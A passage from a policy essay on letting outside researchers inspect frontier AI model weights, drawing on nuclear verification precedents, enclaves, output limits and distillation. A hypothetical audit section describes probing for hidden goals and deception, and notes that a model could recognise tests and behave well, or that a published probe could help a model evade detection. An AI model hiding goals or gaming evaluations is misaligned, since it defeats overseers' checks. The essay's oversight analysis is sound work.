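- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- stolen login details
- access that stays open after the evaluation ends

The paper's summary lists six types of access, which the matrix splits into eight rows. For each row, the matrix gives a rating of high, medium or low to every risk the experts saw. Even asking a model questions carries a medium risk of theft, because someone could train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. Reading a model's internals carries a high risk of theft and of accidental exposure. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to alter the internals the most dangerous type of access overall.

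These ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. The matrix puts reading activations in the same row as reading weights, which is too coarse for outside research. A researcher who sees a few activations on a screen poses a much smaller risk than one who can copy the weights, but a company that relied on the row's high rating might refuse both. The study also leaves out access by government regulators, so it doesn't directly cover the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act.

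The paper recommends matching the controls to the evaluation. The controls include screening evaluators, recording their sessions, making their logins expire automatically, and having them work in environments that data can't leave. The paper doesn't argue for keeping outsiders out, though Google has an interest in how much access they get.

### The case for borrowing from nuclear inspection

In 2023, Baker expressed "qualified optimism" that states could verify a treaty on training AI with thousands of specialised chips. Baker expected the main difficulties to be secrecy, cost, and the lack of laws and precedents, but thought each could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have already managed.

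On secrecy, Baker points out that nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. States also accepted cameras near centrifuges and foreign inspectors near warheads. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

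This optimism depends on engineers developing ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and on governments starting with a limited inspection system that they can strengthen later. Baker draws the second point from the IAEA's early agreements, whose negotiators assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report any secret nuclear plants. Correcting that mistake took the additional protocol, which each state had to accept separately.

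Baker's inspectors would check how the chips were being used, and they might not need to learn much about the model to do so. A researcher studying weights wants to learn about the model itself. Baker's evidence shows that states will let outsiders work close to secrets, but it gives less reason to think states will let them experiment on the secrets themselves.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. Krawec judged these equivalents by how hard they would be to build, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want them, and how soon they could start.

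Krawec's feasibility ratings range from high to low. For example, a public database of news, research papers and company announcements about AI gets a high rating, because nobody needs a company's permission to build one. The IAEA runs a similar database for nuclear matters, and it collects new material twice a day for analysts to check. Voluntary reporting by developers gets a medium rating, because companies already publish reports on their models but can stop at any time. A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre gets a low rating, because no international body has the power to demand it.

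These three tools could help an outside researcher, for instance by showing that a company had released a new version of a model since the last evaluation, but none of them would let anyone look inside the model. Krawec recommends comparing several independent sources of information, as the IAEA does, so that a false statement in one is likely to conflict with another.

### What each precedent would look like

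The mechanisms that come closest to letting outsiders study weights are at very different stages.

| Nuclear precedent | Counterpart for AI models | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared reviewers | Vetted evaluators | In use, but not for work on closed weights |
| Sensitive documents kept at the plant | Secure room at the developer's site | Proposal |
| Information barrier | Enclave that runs agreed code and releases limited results | Hardware on sale, evaluation tools at the prototype stage |
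| Mailbox declarations checked at random | Tamper-evident logs of what the chips did | Ordinary logs in use, tamper-evident chip logs proposed |
| Los Alamos and Livermore reviewing each other | Developers testing each other's models | Done in 2025, without sharing weights |

Companies already vet some outsiders. In February 2026 OpenAI launched a programme that checks the identity of cybersecurity researchers before letting them use more permissive models. But a company can't investigate people the way a government can, so deep access at an SL5 site would probably require government clearances. This requirement would exclude many foreign researchers, as it does at the weapons laboratories.

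Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed that auditors work on weights in secure reading rooms like those used for intelligence files. Visitors would leave their phones outside, and nobody could bring in a storage device. A less strict version would use locked-down laptops that only display what happens on the company's computers. Volkov and colleagues cite the leaks of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, which happened after the companies shared the models with outsiders. Neither leak came from an audit, but both show how little a company can do once someone else has a copy.

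Such rooms suit model weights because the files are too large to copy by hand. If the weights take up one terabyte, a visitor copying ten characters a second, day and night, would need more than 3,000 years to copy them all. A hidden camera filming coded patterns on the screen at 100 kilobytes a second could capture them in 116 days, so the guards have to keep cameras out and the software has to limit what the screen can show. These measures would not stop a visitor from memorising a short description of a training method.

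Volkov and colleagues suggest putting the rooms in universities and AI hubs. That wouldn't work at SL5, where the network is completely isolated, so researchers would have to travel to the developer. Volkov and colleagues also ask whether working in the rooms would slow researchers by 20 per cent or by a factor of ten, but don't attempt an answer.

### Enclaves as information barriers

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer whose contents should be unreadable even to the computer's owner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how countries could use enclaves on AI chips to evaluate each other's models. In a simple arrangement between a developer and an outside team:

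1. Both sides read the program that will test the model and agree on it.
2. The chip calculates a short code, or hash, from the program loaded into the enclave and signs it with a secret key.
3. Both sides check the signature. The developer then unlocks the weights inside the enclave, and the researchers unlock their test questions.
4. The program runs and releases only the results that both sides agreed to.

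This arrangement resembles the information barrier in the Trilateral Initiative's plutonium machines. The developer's review of the program corresponds to certification, and the researchers' check of the signature corresponds to authentication. The researchers also need to know that the developer has loaded the right model and not a better-behaved substitute. Scher and Thiergart suggest showing that the weights in the enclave are the ones the developer trained or is using. To show this, the developer could publish a hash of the weights at release, which would commit it to that version without revealing anything useful about the weights.

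Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company strengthened that warning by publishing TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from enclaves by tapping a server's memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the developer has at an SL5 site but outside researchers don't.

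The researchers depend on the enclave more than the developer does. The developer already has the weights and can protect them from the researchers with walls, guards and a careful review of the program. The researchers need the enclave to hide their test questions and to prove that the results are genuine. A dishonest developer that broke into it could forge the signature and the results. As with the plutonium machines, the researchers would want to choose the hardware at random from several identical sets and take some of the others apart.

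Enclaves are also awkward to use because, as Charnock and colleagues note, they still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. On an isolated network, the researchers would have to be in the building. Charnock and colleagues also note that privacy-preserving tools in general need to become more efficient at large computations.

### Logs and rival developers

Baker suggests that chips could keep a tamper-evident log of their activity. Scher and Thiergart describe how a verifier might use such records. The data centre's operator would declare every job its chips have done, and the verifier would rerun some of those jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. This works like the mailbox scheme at enrichment plants.

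Under the IAEA's sampling formula, if a developer declares 1,000 jobs and 10 of the entries are false, a verifier must repeat 206 jobs chosen at random to have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one false entry. If only one entry is false, the verifier must repeat 900 for the same chance. Checking logs at random is therefore a reasonable way to catch a long secret training run spread over many jobs, but a poor way to catch a single job that copies the weights.

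Scher and Thiergart concede that a data centre both sides trust is "a tall order". They are more hopeful about fitting existing chips with a secure processor, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, but most of the mechanisms they reviewed would need years of research.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Both relaxed some of their usual safeguards for the tests. Like Los Alamos and Livermore, each team had the skills to criticise the other's work. But the weapons laboratories share a customer and already hold the same kinds of secrets, while the two companies compete for sales. The companies tested each other's models through an interface, so they could observe how the models behaved but not what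 was happening inside them.

### A search for hidden goals at an SL5 site

Suppose an outside team wants to find out whether a model has hidden goals, meaning aims it pursues but doesn't admit to. The developer keeps the weights at SL5, a security level that RAND judged out of reach in 2024. The example is therefore hypothetical, but each step is based on a precedent or a published proposal.

An inspection team has good reason to ask for more than the ability to query a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The exercise can't show how much access to the weights helped, because it involved only four teams and the successful ones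 also had the training data.

Our team plans to use a probe, a simple formula that tries to tell from a model's activations whether it is being deceptive. The researchers record activations while the model answers honestly and while it follows instructions to deceive. They then look for the formula that best separates the two sets:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations at one layer of the model, and the researchers' software sets the multipliers w₁ to wₙ and the constant b. If an ordinary conversation scores high, the model may be doing something similar to deceiving.

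To approve an inspection, the developer and the team agree in writing on the model version, the program, the layers the team may read and the kinds of results it may release. The developer publishes a hash of the weights so that it can't switch models unnoticed. The team members go through vetting, and the contract gives them the right to publish a negative finding after a security review. Both sides should settle the publication terms before anyone knows the result, because a developer that has seen an unfavorable finding has a reason to claim that it is sensitive.

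The test questions are harder to agree on. The developer wants to inspect everything that enters an isolated network, but the researchers don't want the developer to see the questions early and train the model to pass. The researchers could bring ten times as many questions as they need, let the developer's security staff check them all, and choose the final set at random just before the run. The developer would then learn which questions were chosen too late to prepare the model for that particular set.

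Before visiting the developer's site, the team tests its program on a model whose weights are public. The plutonium machines' open mode served a similar purpose by letting inspectors see how a machine worked on an object with no secrets. At the site, the developer's staff copy the program onto the isolated network, and the researchers work at a screen in a secure room with an escort. They also run the probe on a copy of the model that the developer has trained to have a known hidden goal. If the probe misses that goal, finding nothing in the real model is only weak evidence that it has no hidden goal.

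The activations have to stay inside the facility. A model with 100 layers and 16,000 activations per layer, stored at two bytes each, produces 3.2 megabytes of activations per token. Five thousand conversations of 1,000 tokens each would produce 16 terabytes, which may be more data than the weights.

Activations can also give the weights away. Many of a model's internal steps multiply a list of numbers by a fixed table of weights. If X holds enough different inputs to one of these steps, and Y holds the matching outputs, anyone with both can work out the table:

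W = Y × X⁻¹

Recovering the weights of a step with 16,000 inputs takes 16,000 sufficiently different examples, which about 12,000 words of text might supply. Rounding errors would make the recovered weights less exact. Charnock and colleagues list the recovery of internal parameters, or even weights, among the risks of white-box access. One reading may be harmless, but thousands together could reveal the weights, just as repeated measurements of a warhead could reveal its design. The developer would therefore need to limit the total number of readings across all visits and teams.

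**Review and release.** A member of the developer's staff checks the results before they are released. If the team asks to release 200 three-digit numbers, they contain about 250 bytes of information, and it would take four billion such reports to carry out a terabyte of weights. The reviewer can therefore focus on small secrets rather than the weights, such as the number of layers or a clue to how the developer trained the model. If the two sides disagree, someone independent with access to the full results should decide. The public report should at least give the number of results the developer withheld.

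The public might learn, for example, that the probe caught 90 per cent of the planted deceptions and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest conversations. In 10,000 ordinary conversations, the team would expect about 100 false alarms. If the probe flagged 130, chance alone would be an unlikely explanation, but the count wouldn't show whether the model had deceived anyone. To find out, the researchers would have to read the flagged conversations and look at what else the model was doing at the time. They could do that in the secure room and keep a detailed account there for other cleared readers, much as JASON puts its most sensitive findings in a classified appendix.

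### Research that becomes slow or impossible

The developer's reviews would hinder the team most when it wanted to follow up an unexpected result. Researchers who study a model's internals look at a result, change the program and try again, often many times a day. If the developer needs a day to review each change, the team could make only 20 attempts in a visit of 20 business days, compared with 160 at eight a day. The developer could speed this up by approving a set of tools in advance and letting the team combine them freely inside the room, with a full review only when results leave. This would work better for familiar methods than for new ones.

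Experiments that alter the model would be slower still. The team might strengthen a suspicious pattern of activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes, or train the model further to bring out a hidden ability. These experiments are among the best ways to test whether the pattern a probe finds causes the behaviour or only coincides with it. Because the team would be able to change the model's internals, the developer would probably insist on a separate copy, watch each session and erase the copy afterwards.

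The researchers couldn't use online software or an outside AI assistant on the isolated network. The developer might offer its own model to help them write programs, but that could be the model they suspected of hiding something.

Inspectors also couldn't take the activations home to reanalyse when a better method appeared. Publishing the probe would be difficult, because its multipliers describe the model's internals and could help someone train a model to escape detection. Inspectors would also need the first developer's permission to take the probe to a rival company's site for comparison.

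Another team that doubted the findings and wanted to repeat the test would need its own approval, vetting and access to the secure room. It would also need the same version of the model, which the developer might have replaced by then. The contract would have to require the developer to keep that version, perhaps for years.

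## Where the comparison with model weights fails

### Copying leaves nothing missing

Uranium stolen from an enrichment plant should eventually show up as a shortfall in the plant's inventory, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged. Inspectors could check the file every day and find it intact while a copy ran on a computer in another country.

Copying a centrifuge drawing, like copying model weights, leaves nothing missing. But a spy can photograph a drawing or remember the important parts, and the weights of a leading model are far too large for that. Because the file is so large, the host can make it harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the site, even though it can't count copies it doesn't know about.

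A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights) of one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the host let only one megabyte a day leave the site, copying it would take a million days, or about 2,700 years. A random inspection would almost never coincide with a 13-minute transfer, but a limit on the connection works all the time.

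RAND's security levels include limits on how much data can leave. One option at SL3 lets researchers run any code on the weights, as long as they take out less than about 1 per cent of the weights' size in total each year. SL4 uses hardware such as low-capacity cables to limit the combined output of all network connections, for example to 5 per cent of the weights' size a year. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the completely isolated network in any form, including discs and paper.

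For a one-terabyte model, 50 gigabytes a month would add up to a full copy in 20 months. RAND also calls for several people to review and approve anything that leaves, and for each device that carries it out to hold no more than about a hundredth of the weights. It says companies should assume the weights are effectively a tenth of their size or less, because a thief could round off each number and still have a fairly good model, or might need only part of it. On that assumption, two months at the limit would be enough, so security depends heavily on the reviewers.

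The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and do little harm to legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

A model that serves customers is harder to seal off because its server has to send answers out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that a server send messages only in reply to requests, and notes that Anthropic limits outgoing data to protect its weights. A compromised server could still hide data in its replies. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a way to check for this after every reply. The check quickly caught some kinds of leak, but even after 250 replies it missed others that carried very little data per word. A whole model would be harder to steal through leaks that slow, but a small secret could still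 get out.

The lack of a material balance is a bigger problem for a model's commercial service than for a visiting research team, because a research room has no customers and only reviewed results need to leave it.

### Ordinary answers carry capability away

A power company that buys enriched uranium learns nothing about how to build a centrifuge. A customer who buys answers from an AI model can use them to train another model. This technique, distillation, has three steps:

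1. A developer puts a large number of questions to a strong model, the teacher.
2. The developer keeps the useful answers, sometimes with the teacher's written reasoning.
3. It trains another model, usually a smaller one, to produce similar answers.

Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model made by Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said the method is attractive because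 a developer pays for one expensive query and can reuse the answer many times.

American companies and officials say that Chinese companies have done this on a far larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly used resellers and other intermediaries that hid where the requests came from.

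Distillation isn't illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing ones. AsiaOne reported that when American officials raised distillation in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. One American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

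A limit on outgoing data that stops someone from copying the weights may do little to prevent distillation, because a model's answers take up little space. At about 4 bytes a token, a billion tokens take up 4 gigabytes. If each of the 5,000 answers in the Shanghai project was 1,000 words long, they would total about 30 megabytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to remove one terabyte of weights | Time to remove a billion tokens | Time to remove 5,000 answers |
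|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 seconds | Under a second |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's SL5 limit) | 20 months | 2.4 days | 26 minutes |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (RAND's example for SL3) | 285 years | 14 months | 3 days |
| 1 megabyte a day | 2,700 years | 11 years | 30 days |

The tightest limit in the table would stop a large distillation campaign, but it would let out only about 250,000 tokens a day, far too few for a commercial service. Limiting each customer separately doesn't solve the problem either, because the exchanges Anthropic reported averaged about 670 per account, and many honest customers probably have more than that.

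Distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, as AsiaOne notes, and the copier still needs advanced computing power. Companies are also getting better at blocking it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. A cut of that size to the 16 million exchanges would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million, still far more than the Shanghai researchers used.

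Outside researchers add little to this risk if the public can already query the model, but they add more if the company keeps the model to itself, because their transcripts might be the only ones that ever leave the company. A team that ran 5,000 test conversations would have about as many answers as the Shanghai project, so the developer has good reason to keep full transcripts in the secure room.

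Defences against distillation can also spoil an evaluation. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. An evaluator who sends thousands of systematic questions may look much like a distiller, and would have no easy way to tell that the answers had been altered. A company that uses this defence would need to exempt evaluators and give them some way to confirm the exemption.

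### Researchers can't fix their questions in advance

Nuclear inspectors usually check something both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the gas is below 20 per cent enrichment or how many warheads a missile carries. Engineers can therefore build a machine that checks it and reveals very little else. A researcher looking for hidden goals in a model, by contrast, may not know which part of the model matters until a strange result suggests where to look.

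Researchers can't always say in advance what tools they need. Hurel and colleagues quote Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager, who found "little clarity" about which functions would be most useful to researchers studying a company's model.

RAND suggests several ways to let people work with weights without making them easy to copy:

- They can use functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that runs the model and returns its answer.
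- They can run any code they like on a server that releases only a small amount of data.
- They can work freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

Reviewed functions are enough for a narrow check, but exploration needs much more freedom to write and change code. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability research, the study of a model's internals, in normal use gives users full access to the weights and so meets none of these conditions. Researchers would have to adapt their tools or take them to the isolated network.

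So the host could restrict the amount of output instead of restricting the questions researchers ask. RAND suggests that an approved researcher might get one gigabyte of output a month, which is plenty for charts and statistics. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to steal a terabyte of weights. Fifty people working together would need only 20 months, so the host would also have to limit the number of accounts. It would also have to watch for repeated small readings that reveal more together than separately, as with measurements of a warhead.

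Research that alters the model carries another risk. Hurel and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from changes to the model itself. A jailbreak is a cleverly worded request that gets past a model's safety training for one session, while a change to the model persists and affects everyone who uses it afterwards. Researchers may need to make such changes to find out what causes a behaviour, whereas an inspector at an enrichment plant never needs to reconnect the pipes. Working on a separate copy removes most of this danger, provided nobody later puts that copy into service.

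The weapons laboratories are a better precedent than the IAEA for exploratory work, because their reviewers can pursue whatever looks wrong. But those reviewers already know how to build warheads, whereas an outside AI researcher usually doesn't know how the company built its model.

### A stolen model loses its lead quickly

A stolen model loses its value much faster than a stolen centrifuge design. About half a century after A. Q. Khan took a centrifuge design from the Netherlands, Iran was still running machines descended from it. Models whose weights anyone can download now trail the best closed models by months, so a year after a theft, the stolen model may offer little that isn't available for free.

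Better training methods also make a stolen model cheaper to match. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing power. If the computing to train the original cost $200 million, the rival's would cost $25 million at the same prices.

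This lowers the lasting value of a theft but not its immediate danger. A thief could remove the newest model's safety training and use it for cyberattacks within days, while defenders might need months to fix the software flaws the model could find. The stolen model keeps its capabilities, so it matters less later only if other people have similar models and defenders have had time to prepare. A spy who keeps access can also take each new model as it appears.

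Training methods may stay valuable for longer than any one set of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that stealing these methods could save an adversary years of work, and they warn that methods can leak through conversations or visible screens. A visitor who can't take the weights might therefore still learn something useful. The weights can also reveal some of the methods used to train them.

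Because weights soon lose their value, a developer could compromise by opening a model to deep outside study once freely available models had caught up with it, when a leak would do much less damage. Researchers would learn how models of that kind work, but probably too late to give a warning before the public started using the one they studied. The developer would also have to check whether access to the old model could reveal methods still in use.

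### The host is usually a company

The IAEA has a treaty right to inspect enrichment plants, but no treaty gives outsiders a comparable right to study model weights. The weights are usually held by a company that can set its own terms for access.

Like AI developers, Urenco and many of the chemical manufacturers that admit OPCW inspectors are companies. Their governments accepted treaty duties and can enforce them through national law. A government could do the same with AI developers, so this difference comes from a lack of law rather than from anything about weights. Until such a law exists, a developer that dislikes the direction of an inspection may be able to end the inspection contract or decline to renew it.

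A company also lacks a state's power to investigate people. RAND's measures for SL4 include screening similar to the US programme for people who work with nuclear weapons, with support from counterintelligence agencies if possible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies may be unable to carry out some of the strictest measures without government help.

Government vetting would exclude many good researchers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites an estimate, based on where people earned their first degrees, that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. The government might be unable to clear many of them, either to work for the developer or to review its models. Vetting would also give the government a say in who may examine a company it might rely on for military or intelligence work.

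### Where weights are easier to inspect

Some problems that took nuclear researchers decades are easy with weights. Physicists had to invent preloaded detectors and encrypting foils to compare two warheads without revealing their design, but a computer can compare two files by calculating a hash of each. If even one weight in a trillion is different, the hashes won't match. RAND already recommends that companies use hashes to check their security software against a protected reference copy, and the same method works for weights.

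Inspectors can record a model's hash at one visit and check at the next whether the file is the same, so they don't need to guard the model between visits as they would a template warhead. They still have to trust the computer that calculates the hash, and a match doesn't prove that customers are using that version. If the company rounds off the weights to make the model cheaper to run, the hash will change even if the model behaves almost exactly as before, so inspectors may need to test both versions.

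Developers can also make perfect copies of a model inside the secure site, which nobody can do with a warhead. RAND allows several protected sites to hold copies, although multiple people have to approve each new one. Researchers could alter one copy and compare it with an unaltered one, or two teams could study the same model separately and see whether they reached the same conclusion. But each extra copy gives a thief another target, so the host would want to keep the number small.

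Researchers can test a model repeatedly without using it up, whereas a test explosion destroys the warhead. They can ask a model the same question thousands of times, change something, and then go back to the original, which helps them find rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, a test of 100 conversations will miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time, and a test of 5,000 will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. More conversations won't help if the model recognises a test and behaves well every time, which a warhead can't do.

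### Does SL5 leave room for outsiders?

Under RAND's measures for SL4, which also apply at SL5, "third parties are never allowed access to weights or the protected setup". Taken literally, this would rule out a visiting research team, however well the government had vetted its members.

Yet RAND recommends that, from SL3 upwards, an elite external team test the developer's security by attacking its systems, with access to their design and code and to employees' login details. A developer that follows this advice will already trust some outsiders with very sensitive knowledge. But the team's job is to find ways of reaching the weights, which doesn't require spending weeks studying them.

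SL5 leaves room for interpretability research, whoever does it. RAND expects at least some of this work to take place on the completely isolated network. Customers would instead use the model through tamper-resistant devices that can only run it or train it further. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and one would be of little use to a researcher who wanted to read the model's activations.

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, told AI Frontiers that SL5's strictest rules would affect only small groups, because most work at AI laboratories doesn't need direct access to the full weights. Outside researchers who study a model's internals would need to join one of those groups, so the rules would be a greater obstacle for them than for evaluators who only query models.

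The risk that outside visitors would add depends on how reliable they are. Suppose that 20 employees have access and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 2 per cent. Five visitors as reliable as the employees would raise it to 2.5 per cent. If each visitor had a 1 per cent chance of leaking, it would rise to 6.8 per cent. In this example, the visitors' reliability matters much more than who employs them. Vetting would lower their chance of leaking, and so would short, supervised visits with strict limits on what they could take away.

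The experts RAND consulted also disagreed about whether SL5 is worthwhile. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If either group is right, an absolute ban on outsiders would do little for the developer. The ban makes most sense if strict security can stop those states, but only barely.

RAND presents its levels as guidance for companies to adapt, not as a standard. A developer could therefore treat vetted researchers as temporary staff, count them towards the limit on authorised people, and supervise them like employees. This would serve the purpose of the ban on third parties, if not its wording. But temporary staff normally sign the company's confidentiality terms, and the company can remove them at will. Without separate legal protection for their access and their right to publish,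 the researchers would lose much of the independence that made them worth admitting.
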